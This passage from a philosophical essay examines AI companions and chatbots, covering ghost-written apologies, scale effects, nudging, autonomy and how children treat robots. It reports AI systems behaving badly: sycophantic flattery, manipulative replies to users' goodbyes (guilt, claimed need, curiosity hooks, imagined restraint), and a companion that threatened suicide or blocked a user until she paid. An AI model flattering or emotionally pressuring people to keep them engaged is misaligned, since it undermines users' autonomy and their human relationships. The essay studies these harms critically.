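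Battisti thinks it would also be a problem if a friend dictated Mark's replies. He considers AI more serious because friends are sometimes busy, bad at apologies or unwilling to help, whereas a chatbot is cheap, always available and unlikely to refuse. He cites a January 2024 survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 in which 33% of men and 14% of women had used ChatGPT for relationship advice, though asking for advice is not the same as having it write the message. He also cites a 2023 study in which people who used algorithmic replies came across as closer and more cooperative, but people judged others more harshly if they suspected them of using such replies. Mark's apology may have worked only because Julie didn't suspect he had help.

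Mark's duty also depends on the couple, because Battisti bases these obligations on what partners can reasonably expect of each other. Some couples might be happy to let a chatbot draft their apologies, and Mark could have asked whether his partner would mind.

### Worth less, or worth discouraging

Reciprocity holds up better against the replies than limits or the freedom to leave. Those two conditions matter largely because they help show that a partner cares, and a partner who doesn't care can't gain much from having them. If existing machines neither care nor have a good of their own, a relationship with one lacks something important that a good human relationship has.

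A relationship with a machine can still be worth having. Tiberius thinks that friendships which fall short of the ideal can be useful or enjoyable, and that some people learn from chatbots how to be better company for their human friends. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Danaher thinks that even if robots can't be virtue friends, they can fill other roles and complement friendships between people. Many human relationships also fall short of the ideal. A loveless marriage, for example, can lack reciprocity too.

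A person can also enjoy an artificial partner while knowing what it is. Symons and Sanwoolu say that people who believe they have a close personal relationship with an AI are wrong. Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis, calls such people delusional, but says that those who knowingly pretend a robot is their friend are playing an imaginative game. There is reason to tell the truth to someone who holds a false belief, but someone who is pretending already knows it.

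Even if relationships with machines are worth less than human ones, it doesn't follow that anyone should discourage them. A man who plays chess against a computer misses the company of an opponent, but nobody concludes that he should stop. The critic needs a further premise, most plausibly that artificial partners replace better relationships or leave people less able to form them. Tiberius comes close to the first claim when she calls a world in which chatbots replace human relationships a dystopia. Lott and Hasselberger suggest the second, that "friend-tools" may degrade our capacity for friendship.

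Both are claims about what happens to people who use these machines, so arguments about the nature of love can't establish them. They will also be true of only some people. Symons and Sanwoolu themselves accept that isolated people who can't find human company are likely to be better off with an artificial companion. Even if human love is better, that isn't a reason for these people to give up the companion, because they can't find human love to replace it.

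The strength of the premise needed also depends on what "discourage" means. A sister's advice needs little support, but a ban would have to meet Mill's test of harm to others.

Mark's case needs less argument because his use of a chatbot affected someone else, Julie. He owed her an apology and sent her one written by a chatbot, so she has a complaint whatever the technology's effects on society. Her complaint is a reason for him to write the next apology himself, but it doesn't justify a law against ghost-written apologies. A chatbot could help by asking him, before drafting anything, what he thought the evening had been like for her.

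## The case that small influences at large scale are the main danger

Julie could complain about Mark's apology because she found the chat. Suppose he had never asked for a draft, and the chatbot had just agreed with him that the joke was harmless. He might have apologised later or not at all, and neither of them would have known that the chatbot had contributed. People who worry about scale start from cases like this, where the effect on any one couple is too slight to notice.

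1. A few companies' systems talk with very many people.
2. Each system behaves in much the same way with all of them.
3. So even a slight effect on how people treat each other pushes millions of them in the same direction, and in time it may change what a society expects of friends, parents and lovers.
4. Nobody chose that change, so nobody asked whether it was worth having.

The premise of large scale is fairly secure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used one designed for companionship, so a few general chatbots probably matter more than companion apps such as Replika.

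The second premise needs some care, because chatbots say different things to different people. If Anna and her sister each describe their quarrel to the same sycophantic chatbot, it may tell both that they are right. The answers conflict, but the chatbot has treated both women the same way, and each may now be less inclined to ring the other.

### A million missing apologies

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose 100 million people each discuss one quarrel a month with a chatbot, and this lowers the chance that they apologise from 50% to 49%. Together they would make a million fewer apologies a month. Yet the average user would make only one fewer apology every hundred months, or a little over eight years, which nobody could notice in their own life.

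The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should not ignore effects just because nobody can perceive them. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes every victim's pain imperceptibly worse, and who together cause agony. The missing apologies are easier to see as harms, because each loss falls entirely on one person, such as a sister who never gets the call she is waiting for.

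But a million is only 2% of the 50 million apologies these people would otherwise have made, and a society that lost 2% of its apologies would look much as it did before. For expectations to change, the effect probably has to spread. People apologise partly because others apologise to them. If every two missing apologies led to one more, the first million would lead to 500,000 more, then 250,000, and so on, for a total of 2 million. If every ten led to nine more, the total would be 10 million. How strongly the effect spreads could therefore matter more than its original size.

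Small influences can also do good at this scale. A chatbot that raised the chance of an apology by one percentage point would produce a million more apologies, which is a reason to build machines that encourage kindness. Human friends give bad advice too, but their errors partly cancel out. Many friends would have told Anna that she was right, but some would have told her to ring her sister. If everyone consults the same system, its errors may all be in the same direction.

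AI companions could change what people expect of each other without giving any bad advice. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compares them with email, which changed how quickly people expect colleagues to reply, and suggests that companions could change how available we expect each other to be. A boyfriend who answers the next morning, for example, might come to seem cold. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that people who get used to one-sided, frictionless conversations with AI may come to prefer them, and that if enough people do, the norm of reciprocity could weaken. It also accepts that AI may relieve social anxiety and help people who lack social skills.

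### Planned persuasion and side effects

The claim that nobody chose the change depends on what counts as choosing it. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to change what people do, feel or think. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them to, because nobody intended that effect. Computers have no intentions either, so Fogg calls a computer persuasive only if someone who makes it, gives it to another person or uses it intends to change attitudes or behaviour. For example, a company might design a game to teach children healthy habits, a mother might give her son an electronic organiser, or a dieter might buy a calorie counter.

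Other changes are side effects. Fogg observes, in a passage from his later book that Borenstein and Arkin quote, that most of the ways high-tech products have changed people were side effects. Borenstein and Arkin then set these aside and focus on deliberate nudges. Atkinson (2006), in a review of Fogg's book, proposed a separate word, "compusuasion", for the unintended changes.

Once a company finds a side effect and decides to leave it in, as it might with flattery that keeps customers, the company has chosen that effect. A company could avoid this decision by not looking for such effects, so "nobody chose this" is a poor excuse from a company that could easily have checked.

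### What a microwave oven does to dinner

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that even technologies that work exactly as intended shape how people act. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), he borrows the idea of a "script" from the sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour. A speed bump's script is "slow down", and a plastic cup's is "throw me away after use". He calls the wider process technological mediation, in which a device invites some actions, discourages others and affects how people see their situation.

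One of his examples is a microwave oven. A man wants to prepare meals quickly, and the oven heats food quickly. Together they may produce a household in which everyone regularly eats instant meals alone, though neither the man nor the manufacturer intended that.

Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, describes a more serious case. An ultrasound screen can show an eleven-week fetus, about 8.5 centimetres long, at the size of a newborn baby and apart from its mother's body, which encourages parents to see it as a separate person. The scan also measures the risk of conditions such as Down's syndrome, which makes the fetus a possible patient and leaves the parents to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Parents can decline the scan to avoid that decision, but where nearly everyone has one, declining is also a choice they may have to defend.

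Something similar could happen to quarrels. When Anna types an account of her quarrel with her sister, it becomes a problem to solve, and her sister appears only as Anna describes her. If most people began consulting a chatbot before they apologised, apologising without one would become a choice too. A husband whose clumsy apology made things worse might hear that he could at least have checked it with a chatbot first.

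Verbeek warns that designers can't predict such effects from a design alone, because the effects also depend on how people use the product. The telephone, for example, began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing. The idea of mediation explains how a chatbot could change what people expect of an apology, but it doesn't establish that one will.

### When a toy ignores a cruel remark

A six-year-old tells her talking bear that Maya is ugly and nobody likes her. The bear might laugh, point out that this would hurt Maya, or start talking about trucks. Even changing the subject, which looks neutral, may lead the girl to conclude that such remarks are acceptable. Borenstein and Arkin similarly worry that if adults can behave badly towards a robot without consequences, the behaviour may become entrenched. They suggest that a robot could object when its owner uses a slur.

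A company that makes a talking bear can't avoid having some influence, whichever reply it chooses. People conclude from such examples that no design is neutral, but this isn't quite true of every object. An ordinary teddy bear also ignores cruel remarks, and nobody thinks it condones them, because silence means something only from a thing that usually answers.

Even if a company can't avoid influencing people, it isn't entitled to whatever influence it likes. A teacher can hardly avoid affecting her pupils' political views a little, but that doesn't entitle her to campaign for her party in class. Influences differ in strength, openness and how easily people can refuse them, and a company has to defend the particular one it has chosen. Verbeek agrees that some attempts to steer people are unjustified, and he mentions Orwell's Big Brother as the obvious fear.

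The argument does prevent the bear's maker from claiming that it stayed out of the matter, because the maker decided, or let its software decide, what the bear would do. At a minimum, Verbeek demands that designers check for undesirable influences while designing the product.

### The company behind the companion

Most philosophers who write about artificial partners discuss only the user and the machine. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, also considers the company that runs the machine, which decides how the companion behaves, can rewrite it without anyone's consent, and can shut it down. Lange finds nothing like this in ordinary relationships between people. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtimes, but they can't specify her whole manner with the child or change her temperament.

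Lange thinks that a normal relationship needs three things which a companion run by a company lacks:

- Each party's contributions are their own, and don't come from an outsider's specifications.
- No outsider can change at will how either party responds.
- No outsider can replace either party while the relationship appears to continue.

When a companion changes, its user can complain to it, but the company made the change, and the company isn't part of the conversation. Lange compares this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Even if Roxane had known that Cyrano wrote Christian's words, she couldn't have held Christian answerable for them. Similarly, a companion can promise to be there without anyone in the conversation being bound by the promise, and its user can't make up with whoever broke it.

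Lange concludes that it is wrong to design a product that invites the trust of a personal relationship while the company keeps this power, unless weightier reasons favour doing so. The objection doesn't apply to a companion that users control and run on their own computers. It applies in a weaker form to general-purpose chatbots if their makers do nothing even though they can foresee that people will treat the chatbots as companions.

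This is a complaint on behalf of each user, and it would stand even if the company had only one customer. It doesn't show that society will change, but it does identify a power that the scale argument needs. A company, as Lange puts it, "revises millions of interactions through a single policy change". No church or government could change how millions of people's confidants talk to them so quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had become markedly more flattering overnight.

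The same power makes faults easier to repair. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had become too sycophantic and withdrew the update within days. Nobody could correct a bad habit in a hundred million human friends that quickly. Lange wants companies to give notice before they change how a companion behaves. That would have helped Butterworth when Replika changed Lily Rose, but a strict notice period would delay the removal of a harmful fault. Urgent corrections would need an exception, and companies and users may disagree about what counts as a correction.

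### Harmful traits and their effects on society

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how such faults might arise and whom they might hurt. It maps causes to traits of the companion, and those traits to harms such as reduced autonomy or worse human relationships. The causes include commercial incentives and training that rewards engagement, meaning how much people use a product. For example, training for engagement might produce an anxious, jealous companion, and its user might then see less of his friends to avoid upsetting it. The paper examines four traits closely and another fourteen briefly, and presents the links as hypotheses for others to test.

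Their main claim about society concerns where influence comes from. As companions make up more of a person's relationships, less of the influence on that person comes from other people. Knox and colleagues expect four results:

- Norms may stop changing, because people feel less pressure from one another to change them.
- People may hear less about others' suffering and so do less to relieve it.
- Whoever controls the companions could manipulate many people at once.
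- If companions all recommend what is typical, their users may become more alike.

Many husbands began to do more housework because their wives, daughters and friends argued with them about it. A man who takes his grievances to an agreeable chatbot hears less of this argument, and if enough men did so, the norm for housework might not change. Wives who had never used a chatbot would still be worse off, so leaving the choice to each user wouldn't protect them.

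Attachment could also make a bad system harder to remove. In an experiment that Knox and colleagues cite, people left a small robot switched on more often when it objected fearfully to being turned off. Knox and colleagues imagine the same reluctance among users of a mildly addictive companion. One user's reluctance would matter little, but the reluctance of many might keep a harmful product going.

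Some of the map's predictions conflict. Companions might make people more alike by recommending common choices, or less alike by agreeing with each user's odd beliefs. Knox and colleagues doubt that these effects would cancel out, and both could happen, perhaps with people's restaurant choices becoming more alike and their political beliefs less so. But if any change in how alike people are would fit the map, it isn't yet very informative. To test it, researchers would have to specify beforehand which tastes or beliefs should become more alike and which less.

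### Novels and television

People have worried about new media before. In the eighteenth century, critics warned that novels would give young women false ideas about love. Later generations blamed television for ruining family life, and parents and politicians blamed video games for violence. Society survived all three, and a sceptic may reasonably expect it to survive chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI*, a 2025 analysis of a Reddit community, also calls for research rather than panic. It concludes that AI companionship can be good or bad, depending on the user, the platform and how people use it.

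Knox and colleagues note that American courts have mostly rejected lawsuits blaming video games for violence. Some of the reasons were legal, such as the constitutional protection of speech, so the rulings are weak evidence of whether the games had any effect.

History also gives the scale argument some support. The historian Lynn Hunt has argued that eighteenth-century novels told in letters, including Samuel Richardson's, helped readers feel for people of other classes and so helped prepare the way for human rights. In Brazil, economists compared areas that received the Globo television network at different times and found that women in areas with the signal had fewer children. They linked this to the network's soap operas, which showed small families. If these findings are right, widely shared stories can change what people expect of families and strangers. The findings don't suggest that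 such changes must be for the worse, and many people would welcome these two.

### Variety and resistance

Chatbots from different companies behave differently. Some flirt and others refuse to, and one may urge a user to apologise while another takes his side. If half of the 100 million people used a chatbot that lowered their chance of apologising by one percentage point, and the other half used one that raised it by the same amount, the overall rate of apologies would not change.

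This reply is partly right, but a variety of products protects a society only if their faults differ, and products with different personalities can share a fault. Many are sycophantic, for example. *Neural steering vectors* also reports an analysis of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, which found that models had become more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

Users aren't passive either. People with AI companions negotiate at length with the platforms, according to *Large Language Lovers*, and Lange mentions that users may keep records, compare versions and look for alternatives. A user who knows that her chatbot flatters her can ask it to argue her sister's side. But much of this resistance protects the companion from the company and does nothing to protect the user's other relationships. People also can't resist an influence they don't notice, and a difference of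 one apology in eight years is hard to notice.

### Whether anyone could prove it

Slow social change is hard to trace to one cause. If people apologised less in 2036 than in 2026, chatbots might be the reason, but so might longer working hours, bitter politics or something nobody has thought of. Knox and colleagues say that effects on whole networks of people may appear only after a long time, when they are harder to reverse. That possibility is a reason to start measuring early, but it also makes the argument too easy to defend, since somebody can answer every reassuring study by saying that the harm hasn't appeared yet.

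Only a very large study could measure the effect in the apology example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 49% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 39,000 quarrels in each of two groups. Few universities could manage that, but a company with 100 million users could. It could give a new version to half of a large group of willing users, leave the rest with the old one, and ask everyone later whether they had made up after a quarrel. This study would detect the direct effect of an update, but not a change in norms that had already spread to everyone.

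Even if the effect were proven, it might not be the main danger. Lawsuits allege that AI companions contributed to the suicides of several teenagers. Many philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that small losses to very many people can add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one person. On their view, a million missing apologies wouldn't matter more than one such death. Someone who thinks small losses do add up could conclude that the missing apologies matter more, but would first need better evidence that people are apologizing less.

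## When influence wrongs a person: autonomy, manipulation and paternalism

An influence can wrong the person it works on, whether or not small losses add up across a society. Much of the disagreement between the five positions is about when this happens. People who want machines to encourage kindness have to explain how a prompt can respect the person who gets it, while defenders of artificial partners have to explain how users can choose freely when a company profits from keeping them.

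### The limits of the paternalism charge

Such influence is often not paternalistic, although that is the usual complaint against it. A robot that urges Anna to ring her sister, for example, mostly serves the sister. Borenstein and Arkin accept this. They imagine a child who has spent a long time alone in front of the television, and a robot that taps the parent, who is busy working. The child benefits, and the parent may feel accused of bad parenting.

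This removes an objection to the robot, but also a defence. A government that makes motorcyclists wear helmets can say that the riders themselves will be better off. The robot's makers can't make that argument, so they have to appeal to the child's claim on the parent.

Such claims vary in strength. If a man threatens his wife, even Mill would allow much stronger interference than a prompt to stop him. Mark owed Julie an apology, so a chatbot that tells him to apologize is reminding him of a duty. But no particular charity is entitled to a woman's money, so a robot that presses her to give has less justification, even if the gift would do a lot of good.

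A robot that tries to improve its user's character is again open to the charge of paternalism. This moral paternalism is harder to justify than protection from physical harm. A motorcyclist who hates helmet laws still doesn't want a fractured skull, so the helmet serves an aim he already has. A man who is content to be cold towards his relatives may not share the robot's idea of a good character, in which case the robot would have to change his aims. If it succeeded, his gratitude afterwards would be weak evidence that the change was justified, because the robot had helped to make him someone who would be grateful for it.

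The objection is weaker if the man wants to be warmer and has asked for help. Borenstein and Arkin also suggest that a robot may be less invasive than a drug that alters character, since its owner can switch it off. Switching it off would stop the prompts, though a habit could outlast them. Borenstein and Arkin would not let a government force anyone to use such a robot, even if it made people better.

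### Influence that bypasses reason

In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made an objection that applies whoever benefits from the influence. They compared a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver knows about the law and decides to obey it, so she has made a choice, though from limited options. The man hasn't weighed anything. A gentle influence can therefore interfere with someone's judgement more than an open threat does. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes their view that shaping people's choices for their own benefit is "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

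They don't object to advice. Calboli notes in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* that they think rational persuasion should not count as paternalism. By their standard, a toy bear gives the boy a reason to hand over his truck if it says "Maya has been waiting a long time", but not if it plays a jingle. A chatbot that asks Mark what the dinner party was like for Julie appeals to his judgement, while a robot that makes sad eyes at him when he is tired tries to bypass it.

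The line between the two isn't sharp. Maya's own sad face works on the boy's feelings, but it is also a very good reason to share. The robot's sad face is different because nobody is sad. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges give people reasons, since a default setting, for example, can work as a recommendation. Some nudges even make people think harder, such as Calboli's example of a cooling-off period before an important decision. A chatbot could similarly suggest that Mark wait until morning before sending an angry message.

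In a later paper, *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) observes that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are supposed to correct. He adds that calling a choice a mistake requires some standard of correctness. If Anna has said that she wants to stay close to her sister, the company can apply her own standard when it reminds her to ring, but otherwise it has to supply one.

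### Whether disclosure cures it

Telling people about an influence may not make it acceptable. If a cinema announced that its film contained a hidden message about brushing teeth, the message might work just as well as before, and the audience would only have gained the chance to leave. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether it is acceptable to manipulate someone who knows about the manipulation, but they don't answer.

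Whether influence wrongs a person seems to depend on what they can do with their knowledge of it. If Anna asks her robot to look sad every Sunday until she rings her sister, the sad face is part of her own plan, like an alarm clock she has put on the far side of the room. It would be different if the company had mentioned the sad face only in its terms of service.

Calboli lists several things a company could disclose about a nudge, including its existence, the behaviour it aims at, the bias it exploits and its side effects. Disclosure helps with some nudges more than others. Airports put fake flies in urinals to improve men's aim, and a man can easily see the fly and ignore it. But someone who knows that a company has chosen a default may still not recognise how strongly it affects them.

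Calboli points out that a robot could tailor its disclosure of a nudge to each user and track how each combination of nudge and disclosure changes what people do. A company could use these results to find the explanation that users understand best, or the one that satisfies a regulator while weakening the nudge least. Labelling advice as AI-written, for instance, doesn't seem to weaken its effect.

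Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* discusses a political version of this worry, that inconspicuous nudges give governments power citizens can't properly control. A company's power over its users raises the same problem, and users can't vote the company out. An off switch would help them more than a notice, because it would let them stop the influence once they knew about it.

### Ten questions and three cases

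Borenstein and Arkin offer ten questions for judging a nudge, which fall into four groups:

- Awareness and reasons: is the person conscious of the nudge, and does it engage "rational" thinking?
- Control: can the person influence whether and how the nudge happens, avoid it, and ignore it without bad consequences?
- Benefit: is the act likely to benefit the person, would the person agree that it does, and is somebody else the main beneficiary?
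- Susceptibility: could the nudge lead to a habit or an addiction, and is the person especially easy to manipulate, for example because of age, disability or poverty?

A toy that praises a boy for sharing does rather badly on these questions. He hears the praise but doesn't know its purpose, and it gives him no reason to share unless the toy explains why sharing matters. He can ignore the toy but can't change its settings, and he is very young. Yet a mother who praises her son for sharing does no better, and hardly anyone objects to her. The questions about awareness and control suit people who can already reason about their choices, so they are a poor test of how to treat a child who is still learning to do so.

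A chatbot that urges Mark to apologise respects his autonomy if he can see that it is giving advice, ask for its reasons and close the chat, as he can here. The apology would mainly benefit Julie, though Mark may agree that he would gain too. The chatbot would respect his autonomy less if it told him that it was disappointed in him, or if he came to need its opinion on every quarrel.

A companion that pleads when its user says goodbye does badly on nearly every test of wrongful influence. The married Dane who tried to leave an AI character called Quinn knew that software had written her pleas, so he passed the test of awareness. But the pleas gave him no good reason to stay, since nobody would suffer if he left. He could close the app, though saying no brought more pleading. His attachment made him easier to manipulate, and the company gained from a habit he was trying to break.

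These cases also show that the list leaves out whether what the machine tells the person is true. "Julie was hurt" may well be true, but "I need you" is false when a chatbot says it. A human girlfriend who begs her boyfriend to stay may not be manipulating him, because she may really need him. The list also treats all other beneficiaries alike, although Julie has a claim to an apology and a company has no claim to the Dane's evening.

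### How companions respond to goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how common such pleas are and whether they work. They first found that 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of real chatbot conversations included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A company can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

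De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times for each app, and sorted the replies by hand. PolyBuzz's companions responded manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.ai's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The reported average of 37% leaves out Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

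The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and describing physical restraint. The researchers picked popular characters at random for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some people may choose a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. A user who asks for a jealous vampire has agreed to some clinging within the story, but he should still be free to leave when he says, as himself, that he has to go.

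De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

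| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| The user hasn't answered the chatbot | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
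| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The promise of one more thing produced about 16 times as many messages as the ordinary goodbye (De Freitas and colleagues say up to 14 times). It worked by making people curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue. None worked through enjoyment. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, and one told the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

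The results are limited because people stayed less than two extra minutes on average, with a chatbot they had just started using, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" also invites an answer from any polite person. The experiment had no condition in which Jessie asked a harmless question, so it can't show whether people stayed because they were manipulated or because they were being polite.

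A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of one more thing. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a close relationship.

The last column of the table matters most for policy. Readers rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but they were no more inclined to abandon the app. Companies that use coercive tactics to keep users from leaving may lose customers, but those that arouse users' curiosity may not. Market pressure is therefore unlikely to end the most effective tactic, and people's awareness of the manipulation doesn't seem to end it either.

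### Companions that resist a break-up

Pleas may work differently on people who have been attached to a companion for months. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports the University of Washington study in which one companion threatened suicide. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The woman who received the threat had unknowingly chosen a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. The character had also told her not to wear a dress to a party. She said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

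Others described subtler pressure. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. Another woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. A third had decided to delete the app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) similarly concludes that chatbots exploit attachment and guilt by appearing to invest in the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking to Jessie, but doubted that one short conversation could produce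 much guilt. Some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees did feel obliged to comfort their companions.

The interviews don't show whether a company intended the pressure, and a model trained on human drama might threaten suicide without anyone planning it. Some researchers therefore define the problem by its effects. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, count an interface as a dark pattern if it steers users in ways that benefit the designer and harm the users' welfare, whatever the designer intended. They signed up for five popular companion apps, used them, subscribed and cancelled, and found substantial dark patterns in all five. HiWaifu, for example, showed users a pop-up invitation to chat with similar characters every time they closed a conversation.

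This definition is suitable for deciding what a company has to fix, since the Dane's evening is just as spoilt if nobody meant to spoil it. Intention still affects how much we should blame the company. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, which would take away nothing that users had asked for.

### Children and the right to an open future

The Dane had decided to leave, and the pleas worked against his decision. A four-year-old has few settled values for a toy to override, so it matters more whether the toy's influence helps or hinders him in directing his own life later.

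In a 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future, Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A two-month-old baby can't yet exercise a right to walk down the street, but someone could already violate that right by cutting off the baby's legs. An upbringing can also close off options before a child is old enough to choose among them. Feinberg's main example was the Amish, some of whom wanted to take their children out of school at about 14. He worried that schooling that prepared children only for Amish life would rule out most other careers.

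Teaching a boy to share closes off very few of his options, and a child who can take turns will probably have more friends to choose from. The right supports a stronger objection to a toy that becomes his favourite company and leaves him less able to make friends. It may also count against a company that keeps records of him. Borenstein and Arkin mention the Hello Barbie doll, which sent children's conversations to the company's servers. They also mention parents who feared that companies would use such toys for covert advertising. If a company learnt what made a four-year-old girl feel guilty, it could still use that knowledge when she was fourteen.

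The philosopher Claudia Mills argues that parents can't give a child a fully open future, and that a child who samples a little of everything may miss what comes from growing up deeply involved in one thing. A girl who practises the violin for two hours a day gives up other things she might have become good at. Feinberg himself was also puzzled that we want the grown woman to decide for herself when her upbringing has already shaped the preferences she will use to decide.

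These objections are strong if the right requires adults to maximise a child's options, but weaker if it only requires them to protect the abilities she will need to question her upbringing, such as asking for reasons, saying no and noticing when someone wants something from her. Parents may make many choices for her, but a good upbringing leaves her able to criticise those choices later.

This suggests that the toy bear should explain why Maya wants the truck, accept the boy's refusal and not complain when he stops playing. A toy that begs him to keep playing teaches him that he needs someone else's permission to stop. At four, he can't judge whether the bear's reasons are good, so giving them doesn't amount to getting his consent. But it does give him practice in expecting reasons, which praise alone doesn't.

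### How companions shape an adult's self-image

Adults' characters aren't finished either. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger points out that we form our picture of ourselves partly from how other people respond to us. When friends laugh at our jokes, for example, we conclude that we are funny. Leuenberger argues in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that companions can now shape our self-image in the same way.

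She sees real benefits. A conversation entirely about the user can prompt reflection, as a diary does, and people may find it easier to tell a machine about something embarrassing or traumatic. They can also try out sides of themselves they would hide from friends. A shy man might practise being blunt with an AI companion and discover he likes it.

But an agreeable companion may not object when its user is cruel, so he may not realise that he has been cruel. It also has only the information he chooses to give it. Suppose Mark tells his companion every evening about the jokes he made at his wife Julie's expense, and it always tells him he is witty. It didn't see Julie's face fall at the dinner party, and it can't ask the other guests what they thought. After a year, he may be more convinced that he is a charming husband.

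This is a problem for autonomy even if the companion never pushes him towards a particular act. If he sincerely values kindness but believes he is already kind, he has no reason to apologise and will think he is living by his own values. The ten questions would probably not reveal this, because they concern an act that the nudge is supposed to produce.

Leuenberger argues from common features of companions, not from measurements of users' self-images, and she says the effects will differ from person to person. Human friends flatter people too, but a man's friends can usually see a little of how he treats his wife. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is, which would help someone who suspects he needs more criticism. But a man who already thinks he is charming has little reason to change the setting, which is the same weakness the "opt in" pathway for nudges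 has.

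## Whether children carry habits from machines over to people

Several of the arguments about children hold only if children carry habits from machines over to people. If they don't, a talking bear can't make the boy with the truck kinder or bossier toward Maya after the bear is put away, though it could still take up time he would have spent with her.

People who want machines to encourage kindness expect children to copy a kind machine. People who would leave moral learning to humans expect a child who is used to a toy that always complies to lose patience with playmates who don't. Those who worry about scale would be concerned by even a slight effect if it reached very many children. The two positions on adults' intimate relationships don't predict anything about small children. Children may instead learn separate habits for machines and people, much as a girl speaks differently to the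 dog and to her grandmother. That would disappoint the makers of kind robots and reassure most parents.

More than one of these predictions could be true. A girl might copy a robot's generosity while knowing that it isn't a person.

### How children treat robots

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children to a humanoid robot, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. A researcher controlled Robovie remotely, though 81% of the children later rejected the idea that anyone had. Over 15 minutes, Robovie showed each child an aquarium, played I Spy and asked for a hug, which 94% gave. Then an experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but she put it in anyway.

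In interviews straight afterwards, 54% of the children said it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, 98% said it would be wrong to put a person there, and none objected to putting a broom there. The 15-year-olds were less sympathetic to the robot than the younger children were.

| What the children said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
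| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person can't sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Kahn and colleagues counted an objection as moral only if the child also applied it to countries with other customs and gave a reason such as fairness or harm. By this standard, 31% of the children objected morally on Robovie's behalf and 74% on a person's. While Robovie was pleading, only 3% gave more than a minimal spoken response. The others may have been unwilling to contradict an adult, but their lack of response is a reason not to predict what children will do from what they say about a robot.

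Younger children seem to rank robots in a similar way. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* describes a study by Sommer and colleagues, who "harmed" various things by placing a box over them while children aged 4 to 10 watched. The children thought robots deserved better treatment than other objects but worse than living things. Older children were more willing than younger ones to see someone harm a robot that looked like an animal, but no more willing when it looked like a human.

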